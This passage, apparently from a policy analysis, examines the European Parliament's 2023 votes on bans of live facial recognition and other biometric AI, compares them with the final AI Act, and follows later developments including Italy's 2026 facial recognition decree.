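HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists more than two dozen votes on individual amendments, ten of them on Article 5, which contains the AI Act's prohibitions. The plenary rejected all the EPP's attempts to allow live identification in exceptional cases, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*.

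Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* that the vote on the ban itself was 335 to 235. They also report that an EPP recital failed by 233 votes to 327. In it, the EPP argued that the benefits of live identification, particularly for children's safety, could sometimes outweigh the risks.

The sources are less clear about what the 335 MEPs were voting on. The two journalists present the result as the rejection of an EPP amendment, but they also describe the 335 votes as "in favour". The figure may well come from a vote listed on HowTheyVote.eu, on the committees' own changes to the clause on live identification. If so, the 335 voted to approve the ban, by a margin of 100. The consequence is the same either way, because approving the committees' wording meant removing the exceptions.

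The campaign's allies lost another vote that day, on banning automated behavioural surveillance. In this kind of surveillance, software flags conduct it classes as suspicious, such as loitering, without necessarily identifying the person. Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) gives the result as 277 in favour and 306 against, with 38 abstentions, so the ban would have passed if 15 opponents had changed sides.

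The figures imply that at least 58 of the 335 MEPs who supported the ban on live identification did not support this one. Yet the Parliament's 2021 resolution had called for a permanent ban on the automated recognition of "behavioural signals" in publicly accessible spaces. Possible explanations include new wording and changes in who attended. MEPs might also be expected to support a ban more readily in a resolution, which carries little risk for them, than in a text that might become law.

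### How much the campaign mattered

The campaign's best evidence of influence is that Tudorache changed his position. He met campaigners in May 2022 and announced his amendments soon afterwards. Reclaim Your Face wrote that May that its coalition had "made it". In June 2023 he told the plenary that "we do not want mass surveillance or facial recognition throughout the EU".

But the same article attributes his announcement first to "hearing the views of his colleagues in a majority of the Parliament's political groups", several of whose lead MEPs had publicly promised amendments for a full ban. It says only that this suggests the "big influence" of the campaign's supporters. As rapporteur, Tudorache needed a majority, and he could see which groups could form one. His own group had voted unanimously for the October 2021 resolution. To defend the Commission's draft on this point, he would have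 needed the EPP and parties further to the right to outvote S&D, the Greens, The Left and probably much of Renew.

The campaign may have helped to persuade some of those colleagues, though Benifei, Vitanov and Breyer had all taken public positions by October 2021, long before the 53 organisations' letter.

The EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban in June 2021, but their opinion is a less convincing explanation for Tudorache's move than it first appears, because he was still talking about investing in the "tool" more than three months later. The opinion did give other MEPs an authoritative argument.

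The timing of the German coalition's promise fits better. The coalition took office in December 2021, between Tudorache's speech and his announcement, and one of its three parties, the liberal FDP, belonged to Renew. Svenja Hahn, who co-hosted the November event, was an FDP member. As a liberal rapporteur, Tudorache had good reason to notice that liberals in the EU's largest member state had signed up to a ban. Both this and the fact that he met the campaigners first are circumstantial evidence.

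Leaving out abstentions, about 60% of MEPs voted for the resolution in October 2021, and about 59% voted for the live ban in June 2023, using the figure of 335 to 235. The majority should have grown if the lobbying of 2022 and 2023 had won over many MEPs. But the 2023 vote was a harder test, because the text was meant to become law and the EPP's alternative was a short list of sympathetic cases, such as missing children, that might have tempted some MEPs who had supported the resolution. Campaigners who kept reminding MEPs of their earlier vote may have helped to prevent them from switching, which would have preserved the majority without enlarging it.

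The campaign perhaps most plausibly influenced the vote on post RBI. The Commission had not proposed to ban it, and Tudorache left it out of his amendments in June 2022. In September 2022 the campaign said it still had to convince him on this point, and eight months later the committees adopted a ban with one exception. But Benifei had also asked for a complete ban, and Tudorache needed S&D's votes, so ordinary bargaining between the groups could have produced the same compromise.

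## What the June 2023 position banned and what became law

The MEPs' June 2023 position included six prohibitions on the technologies the campaign was fighting, written as amendments to Article 5 of the Commission's draft. The full text later appeared in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024).

### The six prohibitions

MEPs reduced the Commission's clause on real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) to a plain ban on its use in publicly accessible spaces. They deleted the three exceptions and the procedure for authorising them. They also deleted the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", which extended the ban from the police to everyone, including supermarkets and football clubs. The ban covered privately owned places that are open to the public, but not online spaces, which the annex to the campaign's petition had included. It applied only to use, so a European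 company could have kept building live systems and selling them abroad.

MEPs defined "real-time" identification to include "limited delays", so that police could not evade the ban by briefly delaying a search. The Commission had written "limited short delays", and deleting "short" would have made evasion slightly harder. MEPs did not set how long a delay must be before a search no longer counts as real-time.

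The ban on post RBI applied to recorded footage of publicly accessible spaces. Its one exception was for police searches connected to a specific serious crime that had already happened, if the search was strictly necessary and had "pre-judicial authorisation", presumably a slip for prior authorisation by a judge. MEPs defined serious crime by reference to Article 83(1) of the EU's treaty, which lists areas such as terrorism, human trafficking, drugs, corruption and organised crime, but not murder. Read literally, the text would have stopped police from using post RBI to identify a killer unless the killing also fell under a listed area, such as terrorism or organised crime. MEPs probably did not intend this.

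MEPs banned AI that infers emotions in policing, border management, workplaces and education, but left shops free to use it on their customers. The drafting is again inconsistent, because MEPs kept the rapporteurs' broad definition of emotion recognition, which includes thoughts, states of mind and intentions, but the ban mentions only "emotions".

The ban on predictive policing covered predictions of offences, and assessments of whether someone would offend or reoffend, if they drew on profiling, personality traits, a person's location or past criminal behaviour. It applied to individuals and groups, to crimes and administrative offences, and to any user. A score that helps a judge decide on bail would probably have been illegal. Maps of streets where burglaries are likely are a harder case, because old crime reports may or may not count as the "past criminal behaviour" of a group.

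The June 2023 position would have banned biometric categorisation of people by "sensitive or protected" characteristics, except in approved therapies to which the patient had consented. The European Parliament's summary gave gender, race, citizenship status, religion and political orientation as examples. EU law also protects people from age discrimination, so the ban might have covered software that estimates whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol.

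Finally, MEPs banned AI systems that build or expand face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security footage, as Clearview AI had done. The 2021 resolution had also asked for a ban on police consulting databases that someone else had already scraped, but the 2023 position did not clearly include one.

The final AI Act, which the Parliament approved in March 2024, kept the scraping ban almost word for word, dropped the ban on after-the-fact ("post") remote biometric identification, and narrowed the other four bans.

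| Practice | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban for police only, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects in listed crimes. Needs a national law and authorisation (Article 5) |
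| Post RBI | Ban on searching footage of public spaces, except by police with judicial authorisation, for a listed serious crime | No ban, but a high-risk use. Police need authorisation to search for a suspect or convicted person, though not for the initial identification of a suspect. No untargeted police searches (Article 26(10)) |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5) |
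| Predictive policing | Ban on predictions from profiling, traits, location or past offending, for individuals and groups | Ban on predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits (Article 5) |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban on sorting by any sensitive or protected characteristic, except in therapy with consent | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exemption for some police work (Article 5) |
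| Face scraping | Ban on AI that builds or expands face databases by untargeted scraping | The same (Article 5) |

The final ban on predictive policing covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling a person, so it may no longer apply if police also use an objective fact linked to a crime.

### Four cases

Suppose a child disappears at a railway station and the police have a recent photograph. Under the Parliament's text, they could not have searched live camera feeds for her face, even with a judge's permission. They could have searched recordings only if they could link her disappearance to a listed crime such as trafficking. Without that link, officers would have had to watch the footage themselves. Under the final Act, the police can run the live search if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves. In an emergency, they can start immediately and request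 approval within 24 hours. This is the most difficult case for supporters of the full ban, which is presumably why the EPP stressed children's safety.

The Parliament's text would have barred police from using facial recognition on protest footage to identify a demonstrator who broke a shop window, because vandalism is not on the treaty's list. The final Act allows that search, and police need no authorisation if it is an initial identification based on objective facts. They cannot identify everyone in the footage just to learn who attended, because the Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence. But "link" is a vague term, and police who treated a whole march as a crime scene would test its limits.

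The cameras at the 2024 Paris Olympics would have been legal under both texts. A 2023 French law allowed software to flag events such as abandoned bags, sudden crowd movements and people entering forbidden areas, but excluded facial recognition. The software does not compare anyone with a database, so it is not remote biometric identification (RBI), and detecting that someone is walking the wrong way is not emotion recognition. Only the separate proposed ban on behavioural surveillance, which narrowly failed in June 2023, might have stopped it.

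The Parliament's June 2023 position included a ban on emotion recognition at borders. MEPs almost certainly meant the ban to cover lie detectors, although a manufacturer could have argued that lying is not an emotion. The EU had funded one such project, iBorderCtrl, which tested software that looked for signs of deceit in travellers' faces. The final Act lists polygraphs and similar tools for migration authorities as high-risk systems, so authorities may use them if other laws permit it.

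### Migrants

EDRi celebrated the June 2023 vote but complained that the Parliament's support for people's rights did not extend to protecting migrants. It wanted bans on AI that authorities might use to predict where migrants will travel and then push them back, and on risk scores for individual travellers.

The text Tudorache and Benifei negotiated partly addressed the use of AI at borders. It banned emotion recognition in border management, and the European Parliament added border systems that detect, recognise or identify people to the high-risk list. High-risk systems require testing, documentation and human oversight. These requirements make a system more reliable but don't address whether the authorities should use it at all. For example, an accurate forecast of migrants' routes can still help a coastguard turn boats back unlawfully.

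The final Act weakened protections at borders further. It dropped the ban on emotion recognition there, and its preamble excludes border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces", so the restrictions on live remote biometric identification do not apply in those areas.

### The argument over exceptions

Defenders of police use of live RBI argue that some searches save lives. They say judges and limits on time and place can confine the technology to those searches, so the law should allow narrow use. Their conclusion also assumes that scanning thousands of passers-by and deleting their data does them little enough harm to be worth it.

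There is little evidence that live searches often save lives, though nobody can rule out that one someday will. The London police's arrest figures show that cameras find wanted people, but not that they help rescue victims. To save an abducted child, the police need a usable photograph, a camera in the right place and a visible face, all within hours. Defenders can fairly reply that such cases are rare everywhere, that one rescue might justify many failed searches, and that a ban prevents police from gathering the missing evidence. That reply is weakened by the lack of a clear record of rescues in Britain, where police have used live systems for years.

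Opponents doubt that judges can limit the use of a system that a city must keep installed for emergencies. A judge decides when the police switch it on, but a city that has paid for it will look for other uses. Defenders can point to wiretapping, where telephone companies keep the equipment permanently in place and courts control its use. The comparison has some force, though a wiretap targets one person's calls and a live search scans a whole crowd to find one person. The police can also bring cameras in a van, as London's do. That removes the need for a permanent system in planned operations, but not in the search for a child who vanished an hour ago.

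The breadth of the crime list is a separate problem. The final Act lists 16 categories of crime, half as many as the Commission's draft, and the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. Drug trafficking and environmental crime are still on the list with murder and terrorism, so police may still be able to use facial recognition to find the smuggler of exotic plants in EDRi's example. A large city always contains someone wanted for drug trafficking, so its police could apply for one authorisation after another. Defenders of the Act reply that judges must refuse any search that is not strictly necessary. But a legislator who distrusted that safeguard could remove the exception for suspects and keep those for missing people and imminent threats.

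The objection to crime lists therefore supports shorter lists, not a total ban. The case for a total ban depends mostly on the harm to passers-by and on the fear that a system built for emergencies will be used for other purposes. A judge's approval does not reduce that harm, since the crowd is scanned either way. Both sides have to guess whether use will spread beyond emergencies.

### The trilogue of December 2023

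The Council's position going into the trilogue allowed police to use live remote biometric identification and contained none of the Parliament's new biometric bans. Negotiators settled most of the remaining disputes in a long session that ended late on 8 December 2023.

The Parliament gave up its unconditional ban on live remote biometric identification (RBI), its ban on RBI from recorded footage, and its bans on emotion recognition by police and border authorities. It also gave up its ban on live RBI by private operators, leaving mainly the GDPR to regulate its use in shops and stadiums. And it accepted that the Act would not apply to AI used exclusively for national security, which governments tend to define broadly.

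In return, the Council accepted the scraping ban and narrower versions of the bans on emotion recognition, categorisation and predictive policing. The Parliament also got tighter conditions on live remote biometric identification than the Commission had proposed. Police must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database before using it, though in an emergency they can register it later. They must report each use to regulators, and delete the data if a judge refuses authorisation. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, and member states can pass stricter laws. Outside biometrics, the Parliament secured binding duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which France, Germany and Italy had resisted.

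Benifei credited the Parliament's resilience with keeping rights and freedoms at the centre of the law, and Tudorache stressed that the EU was the first in the world with robust rules on AI. A better defence of the deal is that the Parliament could not pass a law alone. If the talks had collapsed, the EU would have had no ban on scraping or on emotion recognition at work, and live facial recognition would have stayed under the data protection rules that the campaign thought too weak.

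EDRi's Ella Jakubowska said it was hard to be excited about a law that had taken steps to legalise live facial recognition across the EU, though she acknowledged that the Parliament had fought hard to limit the damage. "Legalise" is partly right. The Act sets out what a national law allowing police to use live RBI may contain, which is the danger that 53 organisations had described in May 2022. But the Act does not itself authorise any police force to use live RBI, and the ban is complete in any country that passes no such law.

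### The bans in force

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Member states decide whether to fine public authorities.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendance was a petty offence and not on the AI Act's list of serious crimes, so live identification would have been illegal. It was less clear whether the Hungarian system counted as live, since police sent still images to an institute for comparison. If it counted as "post" (after-the-fact) remote biometric identification, Article 26(10) would have been the relevant rule, but it did not yet apply.

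In June 2026 MEPs approved amendments to the AI Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of real people, and on using AI to create child sexual abuse material. They also postponed the high-risk rules for areas such as biometrics from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 26(10), which limits police searches of recorded footage, is one of those rules, so it seems to be delayed too.

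The European Parliament described the amendments as keeping the law's main provisions, and the amendments do not appear to have changed the earlier biometric bans. The Commission still treated the ban on live remote biometric identification as current a few weeks later, when Italy prepared to use the exceptions.

### Italy

Italy's government drafted a decree on police use of AI to bring national law into line with the AI Act. The Chamber of Deputies halted a vote on it on 30 July 2026 after criticism from the opposition, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). In the same week, a Commission spokesperson said facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was clearly prohibited, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto* (2026). The spokesperson did not mention the rule's exceptions, which allow a member state to do much of what Italy was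 planning.

The cabinet approved an amended version on 4 August. It took effect on 30 September as Legislative Decree 160, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

Article 8 of the decree allows live identification in two situations, as Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) explains. Police can use it to prevent a specific and serious threat, such as a terrorist attack, or to find missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They must build a database for each operation, from police archives or lawfully obtained images, and delete it when the authorisation expires. Article 8 leaves out the AI Act's most contested exception, the one for suspects. However, *Relazione per l’audizione* (Micozzi, 2026), a lawyer's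 evidence to parliament on the draft, described a separate route for live identification within legal proceedings, so police may still be able to look for suspects that way.

The weakest safeguard is the authorisation. Il Post reported that police would apply to a public prosecutor, although in comparable matters Italian law requires a judge who belongs to neither side. In urgent cases, police can start after telling the prosecutor orally. They then have 24 hours to apply, and the decision can take up to another 24. The government spoke of a double check by prosecutor and judge, but the deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, did not explain how the two would divide the work. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled, in an Estonian case about telephone data, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve access to the data. A defendant could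 argue that the same applies to facial recognition, although the AI Act requires only a "judicial authority" and Italian prosecutors are members of the judiciary.

Padella (2026) argues in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* that oral starts and 15-day authorisations conflict with the AI Act. The objection to oral starts looks weak, because the Act lets police begin without authorisation in an emergency if they request it within 24 hours. The objection to 15-day authorisations is stronger. The Act sets no maximum, but scanning a station for 15 days is hard to describe as strictly necessary unless the threat lasts that long.

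Italy chose stricter rules than the EU's for recorded footage. According to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), police can use facial recognition only after a crime and only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect, not to search large archives for an unknown offender. At stadiums, marches and other events with special security needs, police can store images for seven days but cannot process faces in advance.

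Italy offers evidence for both sides of the argument about partial bans. The exceptions in the AI Act served as a template, as the campaigners had predicted. But the government also tightened its draft after the Commission's warning, which would have been less effective without a ban in EU law.

*Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported the change on 1 October, the day after the legal power took effect. It is less clear whether Italian police have used the power yet, because each live search needs its own database and authorisation.
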